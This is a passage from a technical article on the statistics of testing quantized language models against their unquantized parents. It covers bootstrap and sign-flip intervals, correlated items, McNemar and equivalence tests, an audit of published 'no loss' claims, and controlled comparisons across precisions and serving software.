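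The sign-flip test can also produce an interval. The tester subtracts a candidate loss from every difference, repeats the test, and keeps the candidate if the test doesn't reject it. For the six tasks, this gives an interval of 0 to 8 points, wider than the bootstrap interval at both ends. The calculation assumes the differences scatter symmetrically around the true loss, which is hard to check with six tasks. The bootstrap doesn't need symmetry, but it treats the six observed tasks as the whole pool, which tends to make its intervals too narrow on small samples. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, both bootstrap and normal intervals contained the true value less often than their stated coverage, even though each bootstrap interval used 10,000 resamples.

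The two methods can also disagree on real data. In *The Organization of Inference* (2026), which compares ways of dividing work among AI agents, one contrast had a 95% bootstrap interval of −0.158 to −0.008, which excludes zero, but a sign-flip p-value of 0.056, which is above 0.05. The paper calls the result borderline, which is sensible when the conclusion depends on the method.

A more serious limitation is that a bootstrap interval can never extend past the worst task in the battery. Even a resample of six copies of that task averages only 12 points. If the copy completely fails one task in ten in the wider pool, six random tasks will include none of those failures 53% of the time, and the interval will then not reflect them.

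When every observed difference is zero, every resample averages zero and the interval is [0, 0]. *New Evidence, Same Choice* (Saha, Roy Dipta and colleagues, 2026) reports such intervals from tests of whether vision models choose useful physics experiments, and warns that they do not make a rate of zero certain. Several models completed none of the 216 tasks in *MedSPOT* (2026), a benchmark of multi-step tasks in medical software, and the paper takes their [0.00, 0.00] intervals as confirmation that they fail "regardless of sampling variation". However, the exact binomial upper limit for 0 successes in 216 tasks is 1.4%. For no losses on six tasks, the same calculation gives an upper limit of 39% on the share of tasks in the pool that would show a loss.

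### Endpoints that move with the seed

Most software draws bootstrap resamples at random, so the interval's endpoints change slightly with the seed, the number that determines the random sequence. With 2,000 resamples, the lower end of a 90% interval is roughly the 100th lowest value, and the number of values below the true 5th percentile typically varies by about 10 from one seed to the next.

This can change a verdict when an endpoint is close to zero or to a margin. In *Local Predictability and Collective Fidelity in LLM-Agent Societies*, Itkin (2026) made 28 comparisons of models that predict how groups of AI agents change their opinions. Correcting for the number of comparisons moved the endpoints so far into the tails that only about 89 of 100,000 resamples lay below the lower one. Itkin then recomputed every interval with ten new seeds. One interval had barely excluded zero, and 8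 of its 10 recomputed versions included it. Another had included zero, and 3 of its 10 recomputed versions excluded it. The other 26 verdicts stayed the same.

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) used 10,000 resamples for its scaling results because the intervals depended on the seed when it used 2,000. However, *RideWay* (2026), a benchmark for tool-using agents, found that one set of intervals did not change when it increased the number of resamples from 500 to 2,500.

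*Concise-9B* (2026) derives the resampling seed from the data, so a comparison that appears in two tables has the same interval in both. This also stops an author from trying seeds until one gives a convenient answer, but the interval's endpoints still contain random error from the one set of resamples the seed produces. More resamples reduce this error without adding evidence about the model. As *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (2026) explains, they only make the computed percentiles more precise, and the sample size is still the number of test examples.

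A similar mistake occurs with p-values. If none of 5,000 bootstrap draws falls on the far side of zero, the software prints a p-value of 0. By the rule of three, this result means only that the p-value is probably below 0.06%. *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) marks such zeros with an asterisk to show that they reflect a finite number of draws.

Enumerating the bootstrap resamples removes the need for a random seed, and it is feasible more often than the number of ordered resamples suggests. Ten tasks have 92,378 distinct resamples and 14 have about 20 million, although 20 have 69 billion. For pass-or-fail items, the program doesn't need to list the resamples. *The Implementation Lottery* points out that resampling items is equivalent to drawing new counts for each pattern of outcomes. In a paired comparison, each task is lost, gained or unchanged, so a bootstrap of 67 tasks has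 only 2,346 possible tables of counts, each with a known probability. A tester can use these to compute the exact interval in a fraction of a second.

### Tasks that share a source

All of these calculations assume independent items, but benchmark authors often write many questions from one template or take many tasks from one code repository. If the copy fails one variant of a template, it will probably fail others too. The standard measure of the cost is the design effect,

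1 + (m − 1) × ρ,

where m is the number of items per source and ρ is the correlation between items from the same source. Dividing the number of items by the design effect gives the number of independent items that would be equally informative.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, found a correlation of about 0.74 between results on problems from the same template in GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems with many variants of each template. One hundred problems from 10 templates therefore have a design effect of 7.7 and carry about as much information as 13 independent problems. Across repeated draws, the score had a standard deviation of 9.2 points, compared with 2.7 points when the 100 problems came from 100 templates. Nominal 95% intervals that ignored the templates contained the true score only 51% of the time.

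Resampling whole templates or repositories instead of single items helps only if there are enough of them. In Qiu's tests, such intervals contained the true score 85% of the time with 10 templates. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming tasks, they contained it 53% of the time with two repositories and never with one, because every resample of a single repository is the same. *Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy* (2026) had the same problem with 80 database tasks from 10 template families. In its main comparison, one system scored 23.7 points higher than the other. Resampling the families instead of the tasks widened the interval to between −12.5 and +56.2 points, which includes zero. The paper treats this as evidence that the task-level interval is too narrow, but considers the wider one unreliable too, because it rests on only 10 families.

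With so few sources, the exact binomial limit is safer. The tester counts a source as lost if the copy loses any item from it, and applies the formula to the number of sources. When all sources have the same number of items, the share of items lost can't exceed the share of sources with a loss, so the result is also an upper limit on the net loss. With no losses on 100 problems from 10 templates, the limit is 26 points, compared with 3 if the problems were treated as independent.

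The tester can also use earlier results to estimate how strongly scores on items from the same source are correlated. Qiu used 10 earlier submissions to SWE-bench Verified to predict the spread of scores for a typical new one, and was within 3% when the tasks came from two or more repositories. Widening the ordinary intervals by the square root of the design effect restored their coverage to 93–98% for single-attempt scores. These results apply to one model's score, not the difference between two models. To estimate the correlation between losses, a tester would need item-by-item records from earlier quantized copies. That correlation could be lower because the two models share each template's difficulty, or higher if quantization damages one particular skill.

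Duplicate tasks are an extreme case of tasks that share a source. Prejzner's 67-task suite includes ten pairs of tasks that use identical prompts and differ only in how strictly the scorer checks the answer. Removing both tasks in each pair left 47 tasks and raised the p-value of one comparison between two precisions from 0.029 to 0.14.

### Repeated runs at non-zero temperature

Models often run at a non-zero temperature, which makes their word choice partly random, so the same model may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. Running each task several times reduces this noise but does not create new tasks. If a tester runs 60 tasks five times each and sees no losses, the correct limit is still the one for 60 tasks, 4.9 points. Treating the results as 300 independent items would understate it as 1.0 point.

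The tester should therefore average each model's attempts at a task and treat the difference between the two averages as one observation. *CUA-SWE* (2026), a benchmark of agents that write software by operating a computer, does this when it compares models, keeping all three attempts with their task in every resample. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) resamples the questions and then draws 16 attempts from those recorded for each question. The second step is unnecessary for a simple average score, because noise between attempts already makes the task averages vary, and resampling the attempts counts that noise twice. With 16 attempts per task, this makes the interval only slightly too wide, which is safer than making it too narrow.

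Resampling tasks misses anything that affects a whole run. Prejzner ran an 8-bit copy of an 11-billion-parameter model three times at temperature 0.7, and it solved 8, 49 and 48 of the 67 tasks. In the run that solved 8, formatting errors spread from one step of a task to the next. An interval calculated from any one of these runs would not show that another run could differ by 40 tasks. Three runs are too few to estimate how often such a collapse happens. Estimating that requires more runs of both the parent and the copy, with different seeds.

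If a model gives the same answer every time at temperature zero, repeating the task adds no information, so Saha and colleagues do not count repeated deterministic responses as independent trials.

### Bounds for graded scores

Averaging attempts or awarding partial credit produces differences such as 0.2 or −0.4, so the binomial formula no longer applies. Hoeffding's inequality gives a limit that holds for any distribution of scores, as long as the items are independent and the scores have a fixed range. If both models score between 0 and 1 on every item, the difference lies between −1 and 1, and the one-sided 95% limit on the net loss is

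d + √(2 × ln(20) / n).

In the 1,000-item example, Hoeffding's bound adds 7.7 points, while the normal approximation adds only 1.6. For 100 items, Hoeffding's bound adds 24 points, and reducing this to 2 points takes about 15,000 items. The bound is so wide because it allows for the most variable case possible, in which the copy either completely loses or completely gains each item.

A quantized copy usually agrees with its parent on most items, so the differences between their scores have low variance. An empirical Bernstein bound uses the observed variance and assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution. In the 1,000-item example, it adds 4.3 points to the observed loss. Part of that allowance does not depend on the variance and is inversely proportional to the number of items. At 100 items, this part alone is 17 points, so the bound is of little use for small batteries. A tester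 with 60 graded tasks can get a tighter limit by fixing a pass mark for each task before the run and applying the exact methods to the passes and failures, but the result then describes the loss in tasks passed rather than in average score.

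## What published per-item results can and cannot certify

A tester needs to know which items each model got right to compute a paired interval, but most publishers release only total scores. Singh found two public collections with item-by-item records and used them to build an "atlas" of 1,707 comparisons, each between a quantized model and its parent on one task. The parents have between 1.3 billion and 405 billion parameters.

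### The atlas of public records

The first collection, the archive of a public ranking of open models called the Open LLM Leaderboard, supplied 1,398 comparisons. These cover models from around 2023 that community members quantized. The other 309 comparisons come from Red Hat's 4-bit and 8-bit versions of Llama 3.1.

Singh matched items by their identifiers, dropped any identifier that appeared twice, and kept an item only if both models had received exactly the same prompt. If fewer than 99% of the shared items passed that check, he dropped the comparison. He excluded 248 of the 2,055 candidate comparisons. Of these, 179 had no results file and 33 had no right-or-wrong scores. In the other 36, the two models had no items in common, so the leaderboard's scores for parent and copy came from different questions. Nobody could have known this from the scores alone. He also set aside about 100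 comparisons from two pairs of models whose results he had partly seen before registering his plan.

| | Leaderboard archive | Red Hat |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 1,398 | 309 |
| Median discordance rate | 13.7% | 4.8% |
| Median net change, in either direction | 2.6 points | 0.9 points |
| Equivalent within 2 points | 4.9% | 17.2% |
| Detectably different | 26.5% | 6.1% |
| Undecided | 69.2% | 77.7% |

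The last three rows add up to slightly more than 100% because a few comparisons were both detectably different and equivalent.

In both collections, the median discordance rate is about five times the median net change (5.22 and 5.19). Singh concludes that newer methods disturb a model less, but that the net change still understates the disturbance by the same multiple. However, the ratio reflects the number of items in the benchmarks as much as it reflects quantization. Of Red Hat's 309 comparisons, 192 are subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning problems, and a typical subtask has 250 questions. At 4.8% discordance, the quantized model and its parent disagree on 12 of them. If each of the 12 were equally likely to be a loss or a gain, the median net change would be two items, or 0.8 points, which is close to the observed 0.9. With 25,000 questions and the same discordance, chance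 would produce a ratio of about 50.

The leaderboard copies show clearer signs of real change. Most of those comparisons cover a single MMLU subject, which has 246 questions on average. At 13.7% discordance, chance alone would give a median net change of about 1.6 points, well below the observed 2.6. An exact test at the 5% level would flag at most 5% of comparisons if no copy had truly changed. It flagged 26.5% of the leaderboard's comparisons but only 6.1% of Red Hat's.

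The copy and its parent had the same score in 145 of the 1,707 comparisons, but in 128 of those they differed on individual items. In the most extreme case, a 4-bit copy of a 7-billion-parameter model lost 34 items and gained 34 on a test of 198 geography questions. The net loss is zero, but its 90% interval runs from −6.9 to +6.9 points, so a loss of 6 points is still possible despite the identical scores.

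### Why better quantization leaves most comparisons undecided

A typical Red Hat comparison has 250 questions and 12 discordant items. The standard error is 1.4 points, so the 90% interval extends 2.3 points on each side of the observed loss and can't fit between −2 and +2 points, even if losses and gains are equal. The difference is significant only if the 12 items split at least 10 to 2, which is a net change of 3.2 points, so any smaller change leaves the comparison undecided.

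For a typical leaderboard comparison, the net change has to reach about 5.7 points to be significant. Better quantization lowers that threshold to 3.2 points, but it reduces the typical net change proportionally more, from 2.6 points to 0.9. This is because the standard error depends on the square root of the discordance rate, so when discordance and net change both fall by a factor of nearly three, the standard error falls by a factor of only 1.7. As a result, fewer comparisons show a detectable difference, and most still have too few items to show equivalence. At 4.8% discordance, a test needs about 1,030 items for an 80% chance of passing a copy with no true loss.

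Singh writes that the most common result in both collections is an evaluation that can't settle the question addressed in a release note. That is true of single subjects and subtasks, but release notes usually quote MMLU as a whole. The leaderboard's 1,311 MMLU comparisons appear to be 23 pairs of models, each split into 57 subjects. The full exam has 14,042 questions, so at 14% discordance its 90% interval extends only 0.5 points on each side, and a net change of 0.6 points is significant. Every possible result would count as different, equivalent within 2 points, or both. Many of the undecided results therefore come from splitting benchmarks into small parts.

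That split also makes the atlas look broader than it is. Counts per benchmark suggest that the 1,707 comparisons come from only about 30 pairs of models, so one badly quantized copy can affect dozens of comparisons.

### Discordance sets the number of items

Singh used the atlas to calculate how many items each benchmark needs for an equivalence test with a 2-point margin. The table shows five of his 11 benchmarks. The last column shows his counts increased by 39%, to give the 80% power he intended, and rounded to the nearest ten.

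| Benchmark | Records from | Median discordance | Singh's count | Corrected count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Red Hat | 4.8% | 749 | 1,040 |
| MMLU-Pro | Red Hat | 5.3% | 827 | 1,150 |
| MATH | Red Hat | 14.1% | 2,186 | 3,030 |
| GSM8K | Leaderboard | 7.7% | 1,184 | 1,640 |
| MMLU | Leaderboard | 14.0% | 2,164 | 3,000 |

MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU, MATH contains competition problems, and GSM8K contains school-level word problems. The correction matters most for GSM8K, whose 1,319 test problems are enough by the original count but not by the corrected one.

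The variance of the net loss comes from the discordant items, so an easy benchmark and a hard one need the same number of items if their discordance rates are equal.

Singh illustrates this with GPQA, which is harder than MMLU but needs about a third as many items. Some of that gap may reflect better quantization, because the GPQA records come from Red Hat's copies and the MMLU records from older community copies. MATH and GPQA make a fairer comparison, since both sets of records come from Red Hat, and MATH needs almost three times as many items. The MMLU-Pro count suggests that a recent copy might need far fewer than 2,164 items on MMLU too, though that count rests on only five comparisons. A tester with a different kind of copy should measure its discordance on a pilot run before relying on any of these counts.

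A benchmark's difficulty also matters when the tester chooses the margin. The median parent in the atlas scores 37.3% on GPQA, about 12 points above guessing, and 49.2% on MMLU, about 24 points above. A 2-point margin therefore allows the copy to lose 16% of the parent's advantage over guessing on GPQA but only 8% on MMLU. Limiting the loss on GPQA to 8% would take a margin of about 1 point, which by Singh's count requires 2,993 items, more than MMLU requires for the same 8%.

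### An audit of published claims

Singh also audited published claims that a compressed model performs as well as its original. He collected 17 from research papers, official model cards and blogs, and software vendors' documentation. He later dropped one because the sentence he had quoted wasn't in the source.

None of the other 16 sources had set a numerical margin in advance. Ten described the loss only in words such as "negligible", and six gave a measured result. No source released per-item outputs for the tasks its claim covered. Three Red Hat model cards came closest, but their outputs were for other tasks.

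Five of the claims couldn't be assessed numerically. The LLM.int8() paper and a Meta blog post presented their main evidence as charts without usable numbers. Two documents from vLLM, a program for serving models, gave no baseline score for the parent. The AWQ paper's claim concerned image captions, which its benchmark scores on a scale rather than as right or wrong.

Ten of the 11 that remained used evaluations large enough for a 2-point margin. Those evaluations had between 12,410 and 42,701 items, and by Singh's counts they needed between 742 and 2,255. The power correction doesn't change this for any of the ten.

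The exception was the GPTQ paper, which had 1,838 items and needed 2,010. That requirement assumes a discordance rate of 13.0%. The paper would have had enough items at 11.9%, so Singh treats the case as unresolved. With the power correction, the paper falls short across the middle half of the discordance rates he considered, though by only about 50 items at the low end of that range.

An evaluation with enough items to show equivalence may still fail to show it. Singh argues that outsiders can't run the paired test without item-by-item outputs. They can still calculate a wider, unpaired interval from the two models' scores. With 12,410 independent items, that interval extends at most 1.04 points on either side of the measured difference. If the overall loss on those items is 0.9 points or less, the published scores are enough to exclude a 2-point loss. The missing outputs matter more for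 small benchmarks and for conclusions about a single task.

Combining many tasks into one score can also hide a serious loss on one of them. The largest evaluations in the audit had 42,701 items, of which 1,319 came from GSM8K. A copy that lost 20 points on GSM8K and nothing elsewhere would lose only 0.6 points overall. Singh judged each claim by its total number of items, so his result doesn't mean that every benchmark in these evaluations had enough items.

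The audit has other weaknesses:

- **One author.** Two separate language-model sessions extracted the details of each claim, and Singh resolved their disagreements. No second person checked the classifications.
- **Borrowed discordance rates.** No source reported its discordance rate, so Singh took one from similar comparisons in the atlas. For two claims about pruning, which removes weights instead of rounding them, the closest match was a group of 4-bit quantized models.
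- **Revised counts.** The number of claims with too few items changed three times, twice because of the margins that Singh adopted and later withdrew.

An early version of the atlas had 1,155 comparisons and left out many others because of two software errors. Singh found the errors when he recalculated ten comparisons from the raw files. His numbers matched the atlas, but he saw that the program was skipping valid records. The missing comparisons were not a random selection, and adding them raised the share of detectable differences in the leaderboard archive from 17.5% to 26.5%. Singh published both versions.

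The 16 sources are also too few and too narrowly chosen to show how common these reporting gaps are across the field. The absence of margins and matching outputs in these sources is easy to verify and doesn't depend on the borrowed discordance rates.

### Correctness agreement

A publisher can make a paired interval possible without releasing every answer. Readers need only the two accuracies, the number of items, and the share of items that both models get right. Rababah, Qamar and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Equivalency*, call that share correctness agreement. It gives the discordance rate directly:

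discordance = parent's accuracy + copy's accuracy − 2 × correctness agreement.

In the earlier 1,000-item example, this is 70.0 + 69.2 − 2 × 65.0, or 9.2%.

The two models' accuracies alone give much less information than per-item results. Rababah and colleagues prove that if both models score 60%, the share of items both answer correctly can be anywhere from 20% to 60%. The discordance rate, the share of items that only one model answers correctly, can therefore be anywhere from 0% to 80%.

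The paper tests four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters in eight llama.cpp formats, from 8 bits down to 2. The highest agreement was 68.2%, for a 6-bit copy of Mistral-7B on ARC, a set of school science questions. The paper infers that the other 31.8% of decisions flipped, but that figure includes questions both models got wrong. The parent scored 80.8% and the copy 71.0%, so exactly one of them was right on 15.4% of the questions, which is the discordance rate, and both were wrong on 16.4%.

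Even 15.4% probably overstates the effect of quantization. On ARC, Llama-3.2-3B falls from 74.1% at its original precision to 62.8% at 8 bits, then only to 62.0% at 4 bits. Vicuna-7B gains 10.5 points at 8 bits. Rounding to 8 bits usually changes a model less than going from 8 bits to 4, so a likelier explanation is that the team tested the parents with different software, prompts or scoring than the quantized models.

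The ARC results are also inconsistent. The paper reports a Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, of 0.76 for the 6-bit Mistral copy, but the published accuracies and correctness agreement give 0.58. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a passage, the same calculation matches the reported 0.877, and the discordance rate is 6.1%. The HellaSwag figures are therefore more trustworthy, but the paper doesn't give the number of items tested, so readers can't compute an interval.

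### An 8-bit comparison on 307,900 decisions

*Chinese Decision* (Yan and Guo, 2026) provides much stronger evidence about 8-bit quantization. Yan and Guo built three small Chinese models that choose from a list of options. They compared each 16-bit model with an 8-bit copy in llama.cpp's Q8_0 format on 307,900 decisions and published the numbers of losses and gains.

Accuracy should be calculated over 304,822 of the 307,900 decisions, because the other 3,078 have a probability distribution as their target instead of one right answer. The published results confirm this. The largest model's copy gained 1,002 correct decisions and lost 948, and the difference of 54 is 0.0177% of 304,822, exactly the change in accuracy that Yan and Guo report.

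The standard error formula then gives these intervals, in percentage points:

| Parameters | Lost | Gained | Net loss | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 1,185 | 1,240 | −0.018 | −0.045 to 0.009 |
| 2 billion | 1,105 | 1,101 | 0.001 | −0.024 to 0.027 |
| 4 billion | 948 | 1,002 | −0.018 | −0.042 to 0.006 |

All three copies are equivalent to their parents within a margin of 0.05 points, and the data exclude losses above about 0.03 points. Discordance is between 0.6% and 0.8%, at least 36 times the net change for every model. The atlas's ratio of five doesn't hold for a benchmark of this size.

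These intervals assume that the decisions are independent, but many come from the same source record. Yan and Guo found that accounting for shared records made the standard error of a single model's accuracy on general topics more than four times as large. The effect on paired differences seems much smaller. When they compared separately trained models of the same size and accounted for shared records, their intervals for overall accuracy were only about 1.0 to 1.2 times as wide as those from the simple formula, which assumes independence. If the intervals in the table were 1.2 times as wide, they would still exclude losses above about 0.03 points. If they were 4.6 times as wide, the largest factor reported for a single model, they would still exclude losses above 0.12 points.

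The comparison changed the software as well as the precision. The 16-bit models ran in the Transformers library and the 8-bit copies in llama.cpp, so a small gain from one change could have hidden a small loss from the other. In a check of 1,200 decisions with the largest model, changing either the software or the precision alone altered 0.83% of the choices. The intervals therefore describe the combined effect, which is what matters to someone who plans to make both changes.

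The models make each decision in a single step, without writing out any reasoning, so the result doesn't cover tasks in which an early error can affect the rest of a long answer. It also doesn't guarantee that losses are equally small in every subject. About two-thirds of the decisions are medical, and only 3,600 concern finance. A 2-point loss in finance would be 72 decisions, which would lower the overall result by only 0.024 points. The 2-billion-parameter model's overall interval doesn't exclude a loss that small.

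## Controlled comparisons of quantized models and unchanged reruns

Yan and Guo changed the software and the precision together, but Kübler and colleagues at Amazon tested the two separately. They compared quantized copies with their parents in the same serving setup, and reran an unquantized parent on other software and hardware to see how much its answers changed.

They tested instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral Small 3.1 (24 billion parameters) and Llama-3.3-70B. The battery had 25,282 items from six benchmarks: BIG-Bench Hard, GPQA, MMLU-Pro, MATH, MuSR and IFEval, which checks whether a model obeys instructions such as a word limit. The team left out MATH for the 70B model because a parsing mismatch put even the parent's score near zero, which reduced that model's battery to 20,282 items. Parents and copies ran in the same version of vLLM, by default on eight H100 processors.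 Most of the copies were files published by Red Hat.

### The exact one-sided McNemar test

McNemar's test uses only the discordant items. If quantization does no net harm, each discordant item is as likely to be a gain as a loss, so the number of losses behaves like the number of heads in a series of fair coin tosses. With L items lost and G gained, the one-sided p-value is the chance of L or more heads in L + G tosses:

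p = Σ (from k = L to L + G) C(L + G, k) / 2^(L + G).

McNemar's original test approximates the p-value by comparing (L − G)² / (L + G) with a chi-squared distribution, and it treats gains and losses alike. Kübler and colleagues instead compute the binomial probability exactly. They also count only losses as evidence of harm, which halves the p-value whenever the copy has lost more items than it gained.

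With an 8-bit key-value cache, the 8B model lost 1,241 correct answers and gained 1,042. If losses and gains were equally likely, a split at least this uneven in that direction would occur about once in 60,000 trials (p = 0.000017). If the two scores came from unrelated sets of questions, the same 0.79-point difference would have a p-value of about 0.04.

Questions on which the two models score the same don't affect the p-value, so Kübler and colleagues recommend removing those whose scores are unlikely to change. They ran the 8B parent ten times, with some randomness, on a version of MMLU-Pro in which the model writes out its answer, and dropped the questions whose score never changed. This left 6,807 of the 12,032 questions, including 86% of those on which the 4-bit copy and its parent scored differently.

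This saves money when the aim is to detect damage, but an equivalence test on the shorter set needs a different margin, because two percentage points on the full set is 241 questions, or 3.5 points on the shorter set. The shorter set also can't be used to detect losses among the deleted questions, which included 356 of the 4-bit copy's 2,472 discordant items.

### How much an unchanged model disagrees with itself

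Kübler and colleagues ran four lossless controls on the 8B parent. The 90% intervals in this table and the next are calculated here from the paper's printed estimates and standard errors (estimate ± 1.645 × standard error). Losses are in percentage points, and a negative loss is a gain.

| Change to the parent | Discordance | Net loss | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same command run again | 1.3% | −0.02 | −0.14 to 0.10 |
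| Transformers library instead of vLLM | 2.8% | −0.08 | −0.24 to 0.09 |
| One processor instead of eight | 2.4% | −0.01 | −0.17 to 0.15 |
| A100 processors instead of H100 | 2.7% | −0.14 | −0.30 to 0.02 |

The paper reports the Transformers result as a loss of 0.08, but its accuracy figures show a gain of 0.08. None of the four controls shows a significant loss, and all four rule out losses above about 0.15 points.

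The answers change because computers round every sum. Adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different result, and the order depends on the hardware, the software and which other requests are in the same batch. When two possible next words are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then diverge. In the plain rerun, which used the same model, software and hardware, 328 of the 331 discordant items came from MATH, where the model writes out a solution. Those 328 were 6.6% of the MATH items. Four of the other five benchmarks had no discordant items.

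A tester who sees 3% discordance between a parent and its copy therefore can't attribute it to quantization without a control. Even discordance well above the background doesn't imply a loss. The 8B model's FP8 copy disagreed with its parent on 8.7% of items but showed no net loss, while a 70B copy with 8-bit weights and activations disagreed on only 4.2% and lost 0.6 points. Dutta and colleagues suggested treating 5% discordance as a sign of damage, but that rule would flag the 8B copy and pass the 70B one.

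Background variation in accuracy is larger for models that reason at length before they answer. Kübler and colleagues cite Yuan and colleagues, who reported that supposedly lossless changes moved such models' accuracy by up to 9%. Kübler's group tested one reasoning model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, on GPQA and AIME 2025, with 24 attempts at each question. They averaged the attempts and applied a sign-flip test to the averages.

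The paper also included a positive control, the same model with its context limited to 32,000 tokens instead of 128,000. It scored 7.0 points lower, a loss the test detected easily. With an FP8 cache, the model scored 0.16 points lower (p = 0.39), and the paper calls the cache effectively lossless. The paper gives no standard error for this result, but the p-value implies one of roughly 0.6 points, so a loss of about 1 point is still possible. A positive control that lost about 2 points would have been more informative, because it would have shown whether the test can detect a loss near a realistic margin.

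### Which losses the quantized results exclude

The next table covers every quantized copy in the main experiment except the 4-bit 70B model.

| Parent | What is quantized | Discordance | Net loss | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | Weights, 8-bit | 4.5% | 0.11 | −0.10 to 0.32 |
| Llama 8B | Weights and activations, INT8 | 7.5% | 0.02 | −0.26 to 0.30 |
| Llama 8B | Weights and activations, FP8 | 8.7% | −0.04 | −0.35 to 0.27 |
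| Llama 8B | The same, scaled at run time | 7.6% | 0.05 | −0.23 to 0.33 |
| Llama 8B | Cache, FP8 | 9.0% | 0.79 | 0.48 to 1.10 |
| Llama 8B | Weights, 4-bit | 12.6% | 1.73 | 1.37 to 2.09 |
| Mistral 24B | FP8, scaled at run time | 6.8% | 0.09 | −0.17 to 0.35 |
| Mistral 24B | Weights, 4-bit | 10.6% | 0.87 | 0.52 to 1.22 |
| Llama 70B | FP8, scaled at run time | 3.2% | 0.20 | −0.01 to 0.41 |
| Llama 70B | Weights and activations, INT8 | 4.2% | 0.61 | 0.38 to 0.84 |
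| Llama 70B | Cache, FP8 | 4.2% | 0.29 | 0.06 to 0.52 |

For the 8B model, the results rule out a loss above about 0.3 points from FP8 weights and activations. The FP8 cache lowers the score by between about 0.5 and 1.1 points, which is detectable but still leaves the copy equivalent to its parent within 2 points. The 4-bit weights lower it by between about 1.4 and 2.1 points and miss the 2-point margin by less than a tenth of a point. Mistral's 4-bit copy is well within the same margin, so equivalence varies between 4-bit copies even when they come from one publisher.

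Two other differences could have contributed to the cache result. The setting also runs the attention calculation in FP8, and a software bug forced the team to run MATH on one processor for this copy, while the parent used eight. MATH accounts for 101 of the 199 net items lost. However, the parent lost only 18 net items on MATH when it was moved to one processor, so the hardware change probably explains at most a small part of the loss.

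The 4-bit copy of the 70B model scored 17.7%, compared with 57.1% for its parent. It lost 9,383 items and gained 1,380, a net loss of 39.5 points. On IFEval, the score fell from 89.1% to 12.8%. Kübler and colleagues attribute the drop to a bug in vLLM, because the same file did much better when they spot-checked it in the Transformers library.

A bug and rounding damage look the same in the statistics. Lossless controls on the parent would not have found the bug either, because the parent scored normally in the same version of vLLM. The way to find such a bug is to run the quantized copy in a second program. The paper doesn't give a full score from Transformers, so the performance loss caused by 4-bit weights alone remains unknown for this model.

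### Combining tasks

A battery with several benchmarks needs a rule for reaching one verdict. Kübler and colleagues propose three tests of the hypothesis that no benchmark has got worse:

- The **pooled test** adds up the losses and gains from all benchmarks and applies McNemar's test to the totals.
- The **largest-drop test** calculates (L − G) / √(L + G) for each benchmark and takes the largest value. It then simulates coin tosses for every discordant item to find how often chance produces a value that large on any benchmark.
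- **Fisher's method** computes a p-value for each benchmark and adds up their logarithms. Multiplied by −2, the sum follows a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom per benchmark if no benchmark has got worse.

In their simulations, the pooled test was best at detecting a slight decline on every benchmark, the largest-drop test was best at detecting a decline on only one, and Fisher's method ranked between them in both cases. They flag a copy if any of the three p-values is below 5%. Using three tests this way could raise the risk of a false alarm to as much as 15%, though it was lower in the simulations.

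Two of the flagged results are weak for this reason. The paper says its tests can confidently identify losses as small as 0.3 points, referring to the FP8 cache on the 70B model. The three p-values for that result are 0.025, 0.046 and 0.076, and correcting the smallest for three tests gives 0.075.

The other is the 8B copy with 8-bit weights, which has a pooled p-value of 0.21 but values near 0.013 on the other two tests. Those low values come mostly from GPQA, where the copy lost 17 items and gained 4, while the 4-bit copy of the same model lost 49 and gained 42. Since the coarser rounding did less net damage, chance may well explain the 8-bit result.

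All three tests are for detecting damage, so passing them does not show that a copy is equivalent to its parent on any benchmark. To claim equivalence on every benchmark, the tester has to run TOST on each one separately, and all of them have to pass. This rule needs no correction for multiple tests, because if the true loss on some benchmark is at or beyond the margin, that benchmark has at most a 5% chance of passing, so the chance that all of them pass is also at most 5%. Searching for damage needs a correction because each extra benchmark adds another chance of a false alarm.

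Mistral's 4-bit copy shows how much the choice of rule matters. The intervals below are calculated by applying the earlier standard error formula to the counts that Kübler and colleagues publish.

| Benchmark | Items | Lost | Gained | Net loss | 90% interval | Equivalent within 2 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench Hard | 5,761 | 219 | 191 | 0.5 | −0.1 to 1.1 | Yes |
| GPQA | 1,192 | 68 | 49 | 1.6 | 0.1 to 3.1 | No |
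| IFEval | 541 | 64 | 34 | 5.5 | 2.6 to 8.5 | No |
| MATH | 5,000 | 577 | 504 | 1.5 | 0.4 to 2.5 | No |
| MMLU-Pro | 12,032 | 490 | 418 | 0.6 | 0.2 to 1.0 | Yes |
| MuSR | 756 | 36 | 39 | −0.4 | −2.3 to 1.5 | No |
| All items | 25,282 | 1,454 | 1,235 | 0.9 | 0.5 to 1.2 | Yes |

The pooled result passes, but only two of the six benchmarks do. Results on GPQA, MATH and MuSR are inconclusive because these benchmarks have too few items. On IFEval, the data show a loss of at least 2.6 points, so the copy is materially worse at following instructions. This loss is hard to see in the pooled result because IFEval supplies only 2% of the items, while MMLU-Pro supplies almost half.

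Gains on one benchmark can also offset losses on another. Kübler and colleagues tested a pruned version of the 8B base model that lost 6.3 points on MATH but gained 8.1 on MuSR and 5.4 on IFEval. Its pooled loss was 2.6 points.

Requiring a pass on every benchmark takes more test items. If six benchmarks each have an independent 80% chance of passing, all six pass only 26% of the time. For an 80% chance that all six pass, each needs a 96% chance. With 9.2% discordance, a 2-point margin and no true loss, that takes about 3,200 items per benchmark instead of 1,970. A tester who can't run that many can name in advance the few tasks that matter to the decision, require a pass on each of those, and publish the intervals for the rest.

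### Five copies from the same recipe

GPTQ and AWQ use a small sample of text, called calibration data, to decide how to round a model's weights, so a different sample produces a different quantized model. Singh measured the effect of changing the sample on four models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. He quantized each model to 4 bits with both methods, using five samples drawn with different random seeds from C4, a large collection of web pages. Each sample had 128 passages of 2,048 tokens, and both methods received the same passages in the same order. He then tested all 40 quantized models on MMLU (14,042 questions) and on 1,000 questions from GSM8K.

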